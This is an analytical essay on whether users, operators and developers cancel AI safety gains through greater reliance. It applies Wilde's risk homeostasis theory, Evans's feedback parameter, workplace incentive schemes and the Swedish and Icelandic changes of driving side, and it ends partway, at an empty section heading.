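# Risk homeostasis and AI safety: do users and operators cancel technical safety gains?

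## How behaviour can use up a safety gain

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, proposed the theory of risk homeostasis in 1982, mostly with drivers in mind. He held that people accept a certain amount of danger in return for an activity's benefits. If their cars have better brakes, they will drive faster or pay less attention until the danger returns to its earlier level. Many road-safety researchers reject the theory in that form. There is far more support for the milder idea that people respond to safety measures in ways that can reduce the benefit.

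The same question arises for AI. Suppose a company fixes a fault and its AI system now fails half as often. The harm halves if everyone goes on using the system exactly as they did. But people may give a better system more work, or riskier work, or stop reading what it produces, and then the harm falls by less than half and might not fall at all.

A safety improvement can change how users, operators and developers behave. The user works with the system directly, for example a programmer who uses an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as editing files or sending emails) to work on software. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system and sets how much oversight it gets, here the programmer's employer. The developer is the company that built the model and decided to release it. After a safety improvement, the programmer might skip reviews, the employer might drop an approval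 step, and the developer might release a more powerful model sooner than it otherwise would have. Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, or letting the system act, without independent checking.

Reliance on AI may grow as systems improve. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent worried that because generative AI is nearly always right, the people around it "lose their sense of suspicion over time" and end up trusting it with everything. This is one person's opinion, not a measurement, but it describes how accuracy itself could make people careless. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common score for classifier performance, gives a related warning that it is easy to confuse better performance with better safety. A model that makes fewer mistakes removes some chances of harm, but the amount of harm also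 depends on the people and controls around the model, which can change too.

### From compensation to homeostasis

The intrinsic safety gain is the fall in harm that a measure would bring if nobody changed their behaviour. *Risk homeostasis theory*, a driving-simulator study by Hoyes et al., uses "intrinsic" in much the same way, for the change in risk that behaviour may then offset. Engineers can estimate this hypothetical gain from tests or calculations, but once people know about a measure, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had ignored it.

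Risk compensation is any change towards riskier behaviour in response to a safety gain, whatever its size. In a lecture to an injury-prevention conference in New Delhi, Hedlund described this as people "using up" the additional safety through riskier actions. The phrase is a good one, though people may use up only part of the gain. A driver who goes one kilometre an hour faster on better tyres has compensated, but is very probably still safer than before.

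Full cancellation is a much stronger claim, because it means that riskier behaviour uses up the whole gain and harm returns to its original level. The economist Sam Peltzman made nearly this claim in 1975, when he argued that drivers had offset American car-safety regulation almost completely. His theory did not require a complete offset, but he thought his data showed a nearly complete one. Critics later found errors in those data.

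Risk homeostasis implies that behaviour should generally cancel safety gains. Wilde claims that behaviour returns harm per unit of time to a level set by the target level of risk, which is the amount of perceived risk a person accepts in exchange for the benefits of an activity. The cancellation should therefore last. Likewise, if something makes the activity more dangerous, people should become more careful until harm has come back down. Only a change in the target would change harm permanently.

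Each of these claims is stronger than the one before it, so evidence for one is not enough to establish the next. If a room stays at 20 degrees after someone opens a window, a thermostat may be holding it there, or the day may be mild. Likewise, if a safety measure achieves nothing, people may be keeping their risk at a fixed target, they may have misjudged how much protection they gained, or the measure may never have worked.

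Researchers have not always distinguished compensation from homeostasis. Hoyes et al. found that drivers in their simulator overcompensated on specific behaviours, changing them by more than was needed to offset the change in risk, and counted this as support for homeostasis. It is certainly evidence of compensation. But a theory that people return to a fixed level of risk does not obviously predict that they will overshoot it, unless they make up the difference through other behaviours.

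### Better brakes in 1938, better roads in 1949

The idea is much older than Wilde's theory. Gibson and Crooks (1938) put it in a footnote to *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*. They described a driver as tracking the field of clear road into which the car can safely travel and, inside it, the minimum zone within which the car could stop. They thought the ratio between the two stays constant. More efficient brakes shrink the stopping zone, but the driver soon learns this, allows "only the same relative margin between field and zone as before", and is no safer.

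Suppose a driver needs 40 metres to stop and likes to have twice that much clear road ahead, or 80 metres. New brakes cut the stopping distance to 30 metres, so the same habit now leads the driver to accept 60 metres of clear road. The ratio is unchanged, but the spare distance has fallen from 40 metres to 30, and the driver's speed may or may not have risen. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the number of crashes stays constant.

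A decade later, the British statistician R. J. Smeed took up the argument in a paper to the Royal Statistical Society, *Some statistical aspects of road safety research* (1949). He reported a body of opinion that better roads and longer sight lines merely let motorists drive faster, so that there are as many accidents as ever. Smeed agreed that there would "nearly always be a tendency of this sort", but he saw no reason why it should always produce exactly the same number of accidents. He thought some measures would increase accidents and others would reduce them, and that the sensible course was to choose the latter.

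In the terms defined above, Smeed accepted risk compensation but denied that full cancellation is the general rule. Evans (2004), in *Measures to improve traffic safety*, quotes both passages and is surprised that so many people have since claimed to discover the effect, and that others have so hotly denied it exists.

### The feedback parameter

Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher and one of Wilde's harshest critics, also supplied the most useful way of stating what is in dispute. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, relates the safety change that actually occurs to the one that engineers would expect if behaviour stayed the same:

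actual gain = (1 + f) × intrinsic gain

Both gains are fractions of the original harm. The feedback parameter, f, measures how far the behavioural response moves the result from the engineering estimate. Suppose engineers estimate that a redesigned guardrail should cut deaths by 10% among drivers who hit it. The possible results fall into five ranges.

- **f above 0.** Safety improves by more than expected. With f = 0.2, deaths fall by 12%. This could happen if the measure reminds people of the danger; Evans suggests that fastening a seat belt might have this effect.
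- **f = 0.** Deaths fall by the expected 10%. The natural candidates are measures that people do not notice, such as strengthening beams hidden inside car doors.
- **f between -1 and 0.** Safety improves, but by less than expected. With f = -0.5, deaths fall by 5%.
- **f = -1.** This is full cancellation, and deaths do not change.
- **f below -1.** The measure backfires. With f = -1.4, deaths rise by 4%. People who believe that a device protects them far more than it does could produce this result.

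Evans reviewed 24 comparisons and found cases in each of these ranges. But risk homeostasis predicts that f settles at -1 as long as the target level of risk stays the same.

The formula also covers changes that increase danger, which governments and manufacturers introduce for other reasons, such as smaller cars to save fuel. The intrinsic gain is then negative. If a change would raise deaths by 10% with behaviour unchanged, and f is -0.5, deaths rise by only 5% because people become more careful. If f is -1, deaths do not rise, and if f is below -1, they fall. A country's switch to driving on the other side of the road can therefore bear on the theory, although nobody intended it as a safety measure.

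Evans calls the model that assumes f = 0 "naive" and the one that lets f take any value "realistic". He argues against the naive model with a thought experiment about two otherwise identical cars. One magically protects itself and its occupants from all harm, and the other carries dynamite that will explode at the slightest knock. People would surely drive them differently, even if the cars were actually the same and the drivers had been misinformed.

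This seems right, but it shows only that beliefs about safety can affect behaviour, and that a large enough difference in belief will do so. It does not show what happens when a very small risk becomes slightly smaller. Evans himself, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, calls the observation that f will almost never be exactly zero for a visible measure "little more than a truism". The important question is how large f is, and only data can answer it.

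It is hard to estimate f accurately because it is calculated from both the actual gain and the intrinsic gain, and errors in either affect the result. Suppose that the guardrail's true intrinsic gain is 10%, and that crash statistics show a 5% fall in deaths, give or take five percentage points. Then f could be anywhere from -1 (full cancellation) to 0 (no behavioural response). For most of the measures he reviewed, Evans thought f was too uncertain to give a single number, so he assigned only a range.

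The value of f also does not explain why behaviour changes. Evans dislikes the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation, that people are managing their risk. Drivers might speed up in a quieter, smoother car because driving fast is more pleasant in it, without thinking about danger. His objection is fair, and the term is safe only if it describes the direction of the change in behaviour without implying a motive.

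### An invented example with an AI agent

In this simple, invented example, an AI agent causes harm in 2 of every 1,000 unreviewed actions. Its user leaves 100 actions a day unreviewed and checks the rest, catching every mistake. All harms are equally bad. The expected harm is 0.2 incidents a day, or one every five days.

The developer now halves the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, an intrinsic safety gain of 50%. How much of that gain remains depends on the user's exposure, which is the number of unreviewed actions the user allows.

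| Unreviewed actions a day after the fix | Harms per 1,000 actions | Harms a day | Actual gain | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 0.08 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 50% | 0 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.15 | 25% | -0.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.20 | 0% | -1 |
| 240 | 1 | 0.24 | -20% | -1.4 |

The value of f is the actual gain divided by the intrinsic gain, minus 1. At 150 actions, for instance, harm has fallen by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15 a day. The intrinsic gain is a half, so f is 0.25/0.5 - 1 = -0.5, which means the user's behaviour has cancelled half of the gain.

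The user who allows 150 actions has compensated but is still safer than before the fix, while the one who allows 200 has cancelled the gain completely. Cancelling the gain doesn't show that this user is keeping risk at a target level, because they may have picked 200 as a round number, or because there were 200 things to do, and might pick it again after the next fix. To support Wilde's theory, one would want to see the user allow about 400 actions when the failure rate halves again, and about 100 if the rate returns to its original level, with the target unchanged throughout.

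This user still benefits when the safety gain is fully cancelled, because the agent does twice as much unreviewed work for the same amount of harm. The user might consider that an excellent trade. Evans makes the equivalent point about roads, which exist to get people to places, and where some safety devices end up improving mobility more than safety. Whether the trade is good depends on how valuable the extra work is and on whether the people harmed are also the ones who benefit.

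The size of the fix also matters. If a fix cuts the failure rate by a fraction s, exposure has to grow to 1/(1 - s) times its old level to cancel the gain. The number of unreviewed actions would have to double to cancel a fix that removes half of the failures and grow tenfold to cancel one that removes 90%, but an increase of about 11% would cancel one that removes only 10%. The same change in behaviour can therefore give very different values of f. If a user goes from 100 actions to 150, f is about -0.06 after the 90% fix and -4.5 after the 10% fix, so a value measured for one improvement shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next.

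The formula gives no value for f when a fix does not work, because the intrinsic gain is zero and f is calculated by dividing by that gain. Behaviour can still increase harm in this case. If the failure rate stays at 2 in 1,000 but the user believes the announcement and allows 150 actions a day, harm rises from 0.2 to 0.3 a day, entirely because of misplaced confidence.

Besides exposure, users can also change the type of action they delegate. The example keeps the type of action fixed, so harm per action halves in every row. A real user might switch the agent from handling calendar invitations to handling payments. Failures could then become more harmful or more frequent without any rise in the number of actions.

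### Harm per what?

The third column from the right in the table shows improvement in two rows out of five. The improvement after the fix is largest where exposure has not grown, smaller at 150 actions, and absent beyond that. Harm per action, however, shows the same 50% improvement at every level of exposure after the fix. Both measures are correct, but they divide the harm by different things, so whether behaviour has cancelled the gain depends on the choice of denominator.

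The same arithmetic applies on the road. Harm per hour equals harm per kilometre multiplied by the number of kilometres driven in an hour. If harm per kilometre halves on a new road where people drive twice as fast, harm per hour stays the same. Harm per person then depends on how many hours people spend driving, and a fast new road may well lead them to drive more.

Wilde argues for measuring safety per hour or per head, and he draws on how people think about other dangers. They measure success in preventing suicide by deaths per head of population, not deaths per pistol, and nobody judges electrical safety by electrocutions per kilowatt-hour. In traffic, he says, one has to decide whether the aim is more mobility for each death or fewer deaths. A country could increase mobility per death for decades without reducing the number of deaths.

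Measuring deaths per head is convenient for Wilde, since deaths per kilometre have fallen enormously, which would immediately count against his theory if that were the right measure. His argument is still a good one, at least for anyone concerned with public health. Its weakness is that people do not want rope for its own sake in the way that they want to travel. A per-head measure ignores the benefit of extra journeys, and would improve if everybody stayed at home. It also averages in people who never drive. Harm per kilometre remains the better guide for someone choosing a road for a trip they have to make.

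Some denominators are unsuitable for the activity being measured. Evans points out that deaths per kilometre is a poor measure for airlines, because most of the risk comes at take-off and landing and so barely depends on the length of the flight. The measure also distorts comparisons between ways of travelling, because their speeds differ. At the same risk per hour, walking at 5 kilometres an hour carries ten times the risk per kilometre of driving at 50. For this reason, Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw (2012), in *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode*, converted distances into hours for walkers, cyclists and drivers in England. Deaths among men ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 per million hours of use, depending on the mode, a factor of only three.

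Even "per hour" is ambiguous for an AI agent, because a user can run several agents at once, whereas a driver can drive only one car. Suppose the user in the example reaches 200 actions a day by running two agents at the same time, each taking 100. Harm per hour of each agent's running time has halved, but harm per hour of the user's work has not changed. Wilde's theory is about the risk that a person accepts, so the user's hours are the natural ones to use when testing it, though a developer's logs may well record only the agents' hours.

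The number of users can change too. Suppose each user settles at 150 actions and the safer agent then attracts twice as many users. An operator that had 1,000 users and 200 incidents a day before the fix now has 2,000 users and 300 incidents a day. Total harm has risen by half, even though harm per action has fallen by half and harm per user by a quarter.

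## The target level of risk and Wilde's feedback loop

Wilde's theory is mainly about accidents per hour of road use. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) concluded that only the population's target level of risk ultimately determines this rate. He held that the rate, averaged over a long enough period, does not depend on the design of cars and roads or the skill of drivers. He also extended the idea to illness and death that result from how people live, though he called that extension speculative.

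### Around the loop

Wilde later explained the mechanism in *Accident Models* (2011), an article in the ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work. The explanation starts with an individual driver, who has a target level of risk and an impression of how likely she is to have an accident, which may be badly wrong. If the road seems more dangerous than her target, she slows down or pays more attention. If it seems less dangerous, she speeds up, follows the car in front more closely or pays less attention. Whether she hits the target on any particular trip depends on her judgement and skill.

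Every other driver is doing the same, and each action carries some chance of an accident. Over a year, these actions together produce the country's accident rate. Wilde supposes that this rate influences how dangerous the survivors think the roads are, which changes how they drive and so changes the next accident rate. There may be a delay, since people can take time to notice that accidents have become rarer or more common.

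Drivers respond to a new safety measure according to how much safer they believe it makes them. If they are wrong, the accident rate departs from its old level until the feedback corrects them. Wilde uses this to explain accident rates after Sweden and Iceland changed the side of the road they drive on, arguing that the change frightened drivers at first and the fear then wore off.

In an invented example, a town has 100 accidents a year, and its drivers are content with that level of risk. The council rebuilds the junctions, which would cut accidents to 50 if everyone drove as before. Drivers think the work has removed only a fifth of the danger, so they start driving in a way that would have caused 125 accidents on the old roads but causes about 62 on the new ones. If experience then closes half of the remaining gap to 100 each year, the town has about 81 accidents in the second year, 91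 in the third and 95 in the fourth. If drivers had instead believed that the junctions removed 60% of the danger, accidents would have risen to 125 in the first year before falling towards 100.

So a measure can do some good even if Wilde is right. In the first version of the story, the junctions prevent about 75 accidents before their effect disappears. An evaluation that stopped after one year would give an f of -0.25 and make the project look like a success. Wilde gives no fixed length for the delay, so it is hard to know when an evaluation has run long enough.

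I think the link from the accident rate back to people's beliefs is the weakest part of the loop. Serious accidents are too rare for most drivers to learn much from their own. At 0.45 deaths per million hours, the top of the range that Mindell and colleagues found for men in England, someone who drives 300 hours a year could expect to die on the road about once in 7,400 years. Nobody would notice from personal experience if that risk halved. Drivers might learn from the news or from near misses and small bumps, which are much more common, but then the theory works only if those signals track the real accident rate fairly closely. Wilde (1986), in *Beyond the Concept of Risk Homeostasis*, still listed two matters for further research, which were the processes that connect the theory's inputs to its outputs and the theory's mathematical form.

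### The thermostat

Wilde compares the loop to a thermostat that controls both heating and air conditioning. The dial setting corresponds to the target level of risk, and the thermometer reading to perceived risk. When the two differ, the system blows warmer or colder air, just as drivers become bolder or more careful. The temperature of the house then changes, and the reading changes after a delay.

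An insensitive thermometer or a slow boiler will make the temperature swing, but it won't change the average. Opening a window won't change it either if the boiler is powerful enough. Someone who wants a permanently warmer house has to turn the dial, which is outside the loop because the system responds to it but doesn't move it. Wilde similarly thinks that a lasting fall in accidents requires a change in the target level of risk.

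The comparison is helpful, but it assumes that people correct in both directions. Wilde describes the target as the risk that people "accept, tolerate, prefer, desire or choose", and these are different things. If I will tolerate a house at up to 25 degrees, I may open a window at 27, but I won't turn on the heating at 20. Likewise, drivers who merely tolerate a certain amount of danger would take more care if the roads got worse, but would keep the added safety if the roads improved. Wilde's answer is that risk comes with benefits. A driver who is below her target could get home sooner by driving faster, and is giving that up for more safety than she wants. This is plausible for speed, but less so for risks that bring the driver no benefit, such as a faulty fuel tank.

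The feedback loop also works only if people have some available behaviour that can cancel the change in risk. Hoyes et al. suggest that some of the conflicting results about the theory might come from situations where they have none. Drivers in a traffic jam, for example, cannot respond to better brakes by going faster. They could take more risks elsewhere, but Hoyes et al. suggest that adjustments outside the situation do not restore the old level of risk.

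Wilde allows one exception to the rule that actual risk returns to the target. If a thermostat's thermometer always reads two degrees too high, the house will be two degrees colder than the setting. Similarly, people who consistently overestimate a danger will be safer than they mean to be, and people who consistently underestimate it will be less safe. A safety measure that nobody notices, such as the hidden door beams mentioned earlier, could bring a lasting benefit, because people would still believe their cars were as dangerous as before.

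This exception is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the rest of the loop. The feedback is supposed to correct people's mistakes by showing them the accident rate, so the theory needs to explain why it would correct some mistakes and leave others permanently uncorrected. Without that explanation, one can attribute a safety gain that disappears to a mistake that people corrected, and a gain that lasts to a mistake that they didn't. Researchers would have to measure perceived risk separately, for example by asking drivers, to find out whether either explanation is true.

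### What sets the target

Wilde defines the target as the level of risk at which people think they get the most overall benefit from how and how much they travel. Four kinds of expected cost and benefit determine it. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| What people expect | Example for a delivery driver | A change that would lower the target |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of risky behaviour | More deliveries, and so more pay | Pay by the hour |
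| Costs of risky behaviour | A repair bill after a crash | Make drivers pay more of the bill |
| Benefits of safe behaviour | A bonus for a year without accidents | A larger bonus |
| Costs of safe behaviour | An uncomfortable seat belt | A more comfortable belt |

The target is stable only while these four stay the same. Wilde says that economic, cultural and personal factors affect them, and that they can change over years or from one moment to the next. The delivery driver may have one target on an ordinary morning and a much higher one when she is late. The theory does not treat a person's appetite for danger as a fixed personality trait. A country's accident rate could double without contradicting Wilde if something had doubled the risk its people were willing to take.

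The economy is his main example of such a change. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde relates yearly changes in traffic deaths per head in seven countries to changes in their economies. He thinks that economic changes alter how much risk people accept in return for the money and pleasure they get from driving. But people also drive less when they have no job to go to, so deaths per head could fall in a recession even if drivers were as willing to take risks as before. Wilde counts the amount of driving as part of the risk that a population accepts, so for him this is still a change in the target. That makes the target very hard to observe separately from the deaths it is meant to explain, which is one reason critics say the theory can't be refuted.

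It is also doubtful that the target is outside the loop. If a country has a bad year for accidents, insurers may raise their premiums most for drivers who crash. This makes risky driving more expensive, which should lower the target, according to Wilde. The accident rate would then have changed the target, whereas the temperature of a house does not change the thermostat's setting.

The last row of the table raises a similar difficulty. A more comfortable seat belt is an engineering change, but it reduces the cost of behaving safely and so should lower the target level of risk. Anyone applying the theory to a new device therefore has to ask how it affects all four expectations, as well as how much protection it gives.

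### Three premises and a safer cigarette

Wilde's article in the ILO Encyclopaedia gives three basic premises:

1. People have a target level of risk, which depends on the perceived advantages and disadvantages of safe and risky behaviour.
2. A self-regulating loop maintains the actual rate of death, disease and injury that results from behaviour.
3. Only measures that reduce the risk people are willing to take can lower this rate. Technical fixes that leave their willingness unchanged cannot.

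One could accept the first premise and reject the other two. People may have a target level of risk but be too poorly informed, or too set in their habits, to keep returning to it. The third premise depends on the second and on the assumption that technical fixes do not change that target.

Wilde illustrates the premises with a thought experiment in which a company invents a cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked but is otherwise indistinguishable from the old kind. He assumes that people's desire to be healthy does not change and is the only thing that limits their smoking. He concludes that smokers will smoke twice as much, leaving each smoker's risk of death unchanged. He also expects fewer people to quit and more to start, so total deaths from smoking will rise. But people will take no more risk with their health overall than before, so they will cut down on other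 unhealthy habits that they enjoy less. Total deaths from unhealthy habits, including smoking, will stay about the same.

The crucial step is the doubling, which does not follow from the assumption that people want to be healthy as much as they did before. When the price of coffee halves, someone whose taste for coffee is unchanged may spend less on it, the same amount or more. Similarly, when a new cigarette carries half the risk, an unchanged desire for health does not determine how much total risk the smoker will accept.

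Suppose a smoker has 20 cigarettes a day because a twenty-first would not be worth the extra danger. If the danger per cigarette halves, it makes sense to keep smoking until the next cigarette would give less than half the pleasure the twentieth used to give. If that point comes after 40 cigarettes, the total risk is unchanged, as Wilde predicts, and f is -1. If the pleasure fades faster and the smoker stops at 28, the risk equals that of 14 old cigarettes, a fall of 30%, and f is -0.4. If the pleasure fades more slowly and the smoker goes on to 50, the risk rises by 25% and f is -1.5. In all three cases, the smoker cares as much about health as before.

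This is a problem for Wilde, because he defines the target as the level of risk that people think gives them the best overall result. That level will usually move when a technical change lets them get more pleasure or speed for the same risk, so full cancellation is only one of many possible results. Wilde could reply that people don't calculate like this and instead keep to a familiar level of risk. That may be true of some people and some risks, but this psychological claim needs evidence, and the thought experiment assumes it.

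The later steps are even more speculative. If existing smokers are back at their old risk, they have no reason to give up anything else, so the people who cut down on drinking or fast driving would have to be new smokers and smokers who would otherwise have quit. They would also have to treat very different dangers as parts of a single risk budget. The feedback would be extremely slow, because smoking can take decades to kill.

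The denominator also changes. By Wilde's reckoning, deaths per cigarette halve, deaths per smoker stay the same, deaths from smoking in the population rise, and deaths from all unhealthy habits stay the same. Researchers could reconcile any one of these results with Wilde's account, so for a fair test they would have to choose in advance which measure to use.

### Paying people not to have accidents

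Wilde concludes that training and engineering give people the ability to be safer but not the desire. He expects them to use the improvement to produce more or travel faster. He accepts that some technical measures may reduce accidents per kilometre or per unit of output. To reduce accidents per hour, however, he recommends changing people's incentives, above all by rewarding them for having no accidents.

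Wilde is less keen on punishment, although it also raises the expected cost of risky behaviour. He says that evidence for its effectiveness is lacking and that it breeds resentment. It also tends to target particular acts, such as speeding, and no list of forbidden acts can cover every dangerous thing a person might do.

In *Safety Incentive Programmes*, Wilde (2011) makes the same objection to rewarding particular acts. If a company pays its workers to wear safety glasses, they may wear them but become careless about something else. He wants the reward to depend on the outcome, so that workers gain nothing by swapping one risk for another. He also advises employers to keep the rules simple, reward teams as well as individuals, and include supervisors and managers in the scheme.

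The results he reports are impressive:

- Two American mines reduced the working days they lost to accidents by about 89% and 98%. Researchers followed the schemes for 11 and 12 years and saw no sign that the effect was wearing off. Depending on the mine and the year, the savings were between 13 and 28 times the cost.
- A German scheme paid professional drivers 350 marks for every half-year without an accident that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third in the first year and stayed there for more than three decades.
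- California offered ordinary drivers a free one-year extension of their licence for each year without an accident. Their accident rate fell by 22% in the first year, and the drivers whose licences were due for renewal soonest improved more than those who had two or three years to wait.

Not every scheme did so well. A food manufacturer cut its accident costs per employee by only 10%. In one version of the California programme, drivers with clean records received an unannounced benefit, and their driving records got worse. Wilde takes this to show the difference between an incentive, which people know about in advance, and a surprise reward. A surprise could not have influenced their earlier driving, but this doesn't explain why their records got worse.

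Two reviews also support Wilde's view. Guastello reviewed more than 120 published evaluations of ways to prevent accidents at work and generally found incentives and recognition more effective than engineering improvements, staff selection and several other approaches. McAfee and Winn found that incentives or feedback had improved safety or reduced accidents in every study they reviewed, "at least in the short term". The long-running schemes in the mines and in Germany are some evidence that the gains can last, but they are few and may well be unusually successful.

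The main weakness is that a bonus for having no accidents is also a bonus for not reporting them. Wilde acknowledges this but says it affects only minor accidents, since a worker might hide a broken finger but could hardly hide a death. He adds that larger bonuses may make underreporting more common. Even if workers hide only minor accidents, the effect on the figures could be large, because most accidents are minor. Suppose a factory records 100 accidents a year, 90 of them minor. If a new bonus leads workers to hide half of the minor ones, the recorded total falls by 45% without anyone being safer. Team bonuses could make this worse, because a worker who reports an injury may cost colleagues their bonuses. Some schemes take safety credits away from workers who fail to report accidents, but this helps only if someone discovers the accident.

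Concealment is unlikely to explain a 98% fall in lost days that lasted for over a decade, but it could explain a good part of the smaller improvements. Deaths and serious injuries would be a better test, but a single workplace usually has too few of them to show a trend. Wilde also says that no well-controlled experiments vary one feature of an incentive scheme while holding the others constant, so his advice on how to design such schemes rests largely on inference.

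Even if incentives work as well as Wilde thinks, that would be only weak evidence for risk homeostasis, because almost any theory of behaviour, including ordinary economics, predicts fewer accidents when people are paid to avoid them. Wilde's theory differs in claiming that engineering produces no lasting reduction in accidents per hour worked unless it changes the target level of risk. Guastello's ranking puts incentives above engineering, which is compatible with engineering having a smaller but permanent effect.

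## What the Swedish and Icelandic changes of driving side show

Wilde's evidence for the feedback loop includes two national changes of driving side. Sweden switched from left to right on 3 September 1967, and Iceland did the same on 26 May 1968. Road deaths fell sharply in both countries and then rose again, although many people had expected more accidents while everyone adjusted.

The fears were reasonable, because old habits persisted. David Baldwin, an American highway official, reports in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* that before the change, 70% of Swedish pedestrians looked right before leaving the kerb and only 15% looked left, where the nearest cars would come from after the change. Nearly two months after it, about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as had before. The average driver had lapsed into driving on the left at least once.

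In the first two months after the change, fatal accidents were far below the average for the time of year, while accidents of all kinds were about average. This didn't quite match either of the two theories proposed beforehand. One was that the accident rate would start high and slowly fall. The other was that it would start at a moderate level, climb for a while and then drop back to average, which makes sense if caution wears off before people learn new habits.

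### Deaths before and after

Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015), the official Swedish road-casualty statistics, gives annual figures for Sweden and its neighbours. Óli Þórðarson's *Banaslys í umferðinni frá upphafi bílaaldar á Íslandi, 1915-2014* gives Iceland's road deaths. The table includes Finland for comparison because it already drove on the right.

| Year | Sweden, deaths | Sweden, deaths per 100,000 people | Sweden, injury accidents | Iceland, deaths | Finland, deaths |
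|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,313 | 16.9 | 18,144 | 26 | 1,049 |
| 1966 | 1,313 | 16.7 | 16,210 | 25 | 1,098 |
| 1967 | 1,077 | 13.6 | 15,408 | 27 | 973 |
| 1968 | 1,262 | 15.9 | 16,817 | 7 | 939 |
| 1969 | 1,275 | 15.9 | 17,337 | 16 | 1,006 |
| 1970 | 1,307 | 16.2 | 16,636 | 26 | 1,055 |

Swedish road deaths fell by 236 in 1967, or 18%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Injury accidents, including fatal ones, fell by only 5%, less than they had fallen in 1966, before the change.

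Wilde says in one paper that Sweden returned to its earlier trend after about a year and a half, or by early 1969. The annual deaths are compatible with this, but also with a faster or slower return. Chance alone can easily move a count of about 1,300 by 40 or 50 from one year to the next, so the 1968 figure is hardly distinguishable from the 1966 one. Injury accidents had already passed their 1966 level in 1968, but deaths per head never got back to 16.7, although they came close in 1970.

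Whether Swedish deaths were back to normal by 1970 also depends on the trend assumed. Deaths had risen by a quarter between 1960 and 1964 and then levelled off. By 1970 they were back to normal if they would otherwise have stayed level, but still well below normal if the earlier rise would have resumed.

Deaths fell proportionally much more in Iceland than in Sweden, from 27 to 7. They were still low in 1969 and back to 26 in 1970, so the annual figures suggest that they took one to two years to return to their earlier level. The numbers are too small to date the return much more precisely.

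### Fear of the new rule

Wilde argues that the change raised perceived risk above the target level, so people took more care until they learned from experience that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. He makes this argument in Wilde, Robertson and Pless, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a published debate with two critics of the theory. John Adams of University College London took a similar view in a talk reported in *Commercial Motor* (*Adams*, 1987), saying that dire warnings in the press and on television had given Swedes a "national false sense of insecurity".

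This explanation is plausible because drivers had heard for years that the change was coming, and the strange road layout kept reminding them of it. It also explains how deaths could fall while the new rule was causing mistakes. If people had driven and walked as casually as they did in August, those mistakes would presumably have killed more people. Extra care, or something else, must have more than made up for the mistakes.

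For this reason *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* puts both countries in the range where f is below -1. The intrinsic gain was negative and the actual gain was positive. We cannot say much more about f, because nobody knows how many people would have died if behaviour had not changed. If deaths would have risen by 10%, an 18% fall gives an f of -2.8. If they would have risen by 50%, f is about -1.4.

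Wilde can explain this overshoot by saying that people temporarily overestimated the danger. To check that, one would want monthly data on how dangerous Swedes thought the roads were, to see whether their fear faded at about the same rate as deaths rose.

### Other things that changed

The Swedish government also lowered speed limits on the day of the change. Limits of 50 kilometres an hour became 40, the motorway limit became 90, and the limit on other roads was 60 for two days and then 70. By the end of October the motorway limit was 100, the general rural limit was 80, and local authorities could raise the 40 limit to as much as 70.

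Lower speeds fit the accident figures well. A crash at 40 is less likely to kill than a crash at 50, so slower traffic could have many fewer fatal accidents even if people still made plenty of mistakes. Baldwin found roughly this pattern in the first two months. Adams described a dramatic fall in accident rates over the same period, which seems true only of fatal accidents. But frightened drivers also slow down, with or without a new limit, so the pattern suggests that speeds fell but doesn't show why.

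If the return to trend really took a year and a half, Sweden's speed limits can't easily explain all of the delay, because the government began to relax them within two months. The limits could still explain a good part of the fall in deaths during the autumn of 1967, which is the most dramatic part of the episode.

From 1 January 1967, eight months before the change, pedestrians also had to obey traffic signals and use nearby crossings, and drivers had to give way to people crossing on a green light. In the first days after the change, almost 150,000 volunteers stood at the ends of busy crossings. Pedestrian deaths fell from 297 in 1966 to 195 in 1967, according to Trafikanalys, which made up 43% of the total fall in road deaths. Deaths among people in cars fell by only 11% and were back to their old level in 1968, when 260 pedestrians died, still 12% fewer than in 1966.

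So the fall was concentrated among the people the new crossing rules and the volunteers were most likely to help. Careful drivers would also have saved pedestrians, and car occupants can die in crashes that their own driver could not prevent by being careful. But if fear had worn off equally for everyone by 1968, something else was probably still protecting pedestrians.

Some of the fall in deaths may have come before September. Swedes drove on the new side of the road for only the last four months of 1967. If deaths were spread evenly through the year, about 440 would have been expected in those months, and the change would have had to prevent more than half of them to account for the whole annual fall. Even if autumn has more than its share of deaths, the required effect would still be very large.

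Road deaths in Finland fell by 11% in 1967, stayed low in 1968 and returned to their earlier level by 1971, although Finland did not change its driving side. If Sweden would otherwise have followed Finland, the change reduced Swedish deaths by only about 7%. But deaths rose by 8% in Norway and 6% in Denmark, and if Sweden would otherwise have followed Norway, the change reduced deaths by about 24%. The change probably reduced deaths in Sweden, since they fell more there than in any neighbouring country, but these comparisons leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

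Policing and road layout changed as well. Drivers now had to give way to vehicles from the right, and the authorities announced that they would enforce this much more strictly than the old rule. Stockholm got more one-way streets, rebuilt junctions and a new stretch of urban motorway, so Baldwin thought it might be impossible to isolate the effect of switching sides there. Traffic was down only very slightly in the first weeks, not enough to explain the result.

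Publicity could have worked by informing people as well as by frightening them. Every household received a 32-page pamphlet, according to Popular Science, and the song "Keep to the right, Svensson" reached number five in the Swedish charts. People who have just studied the traffic rules may drive better for a while, even if they feel no extra fear. *Effekter av vidtagna trafiksäkerhetsåtgärder under perioden 1968-1976*, a review of Swedish road-safety measures, reports that some groups of road users later knew the rules less well than they had just after the change. Forgetting the rules would make the benefit temporary, as fading fear would.

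Novelty could also have caused the temporary drop in accidents. Driving on the other side takes concentration, and a driver concentrating on keeping right may also notice a child near the kerb. Once the new side becomes a habit, the driver's mind can wander again. This explanation doesn't require drivers to compare perceived risk with a target.

### Iceland and chance

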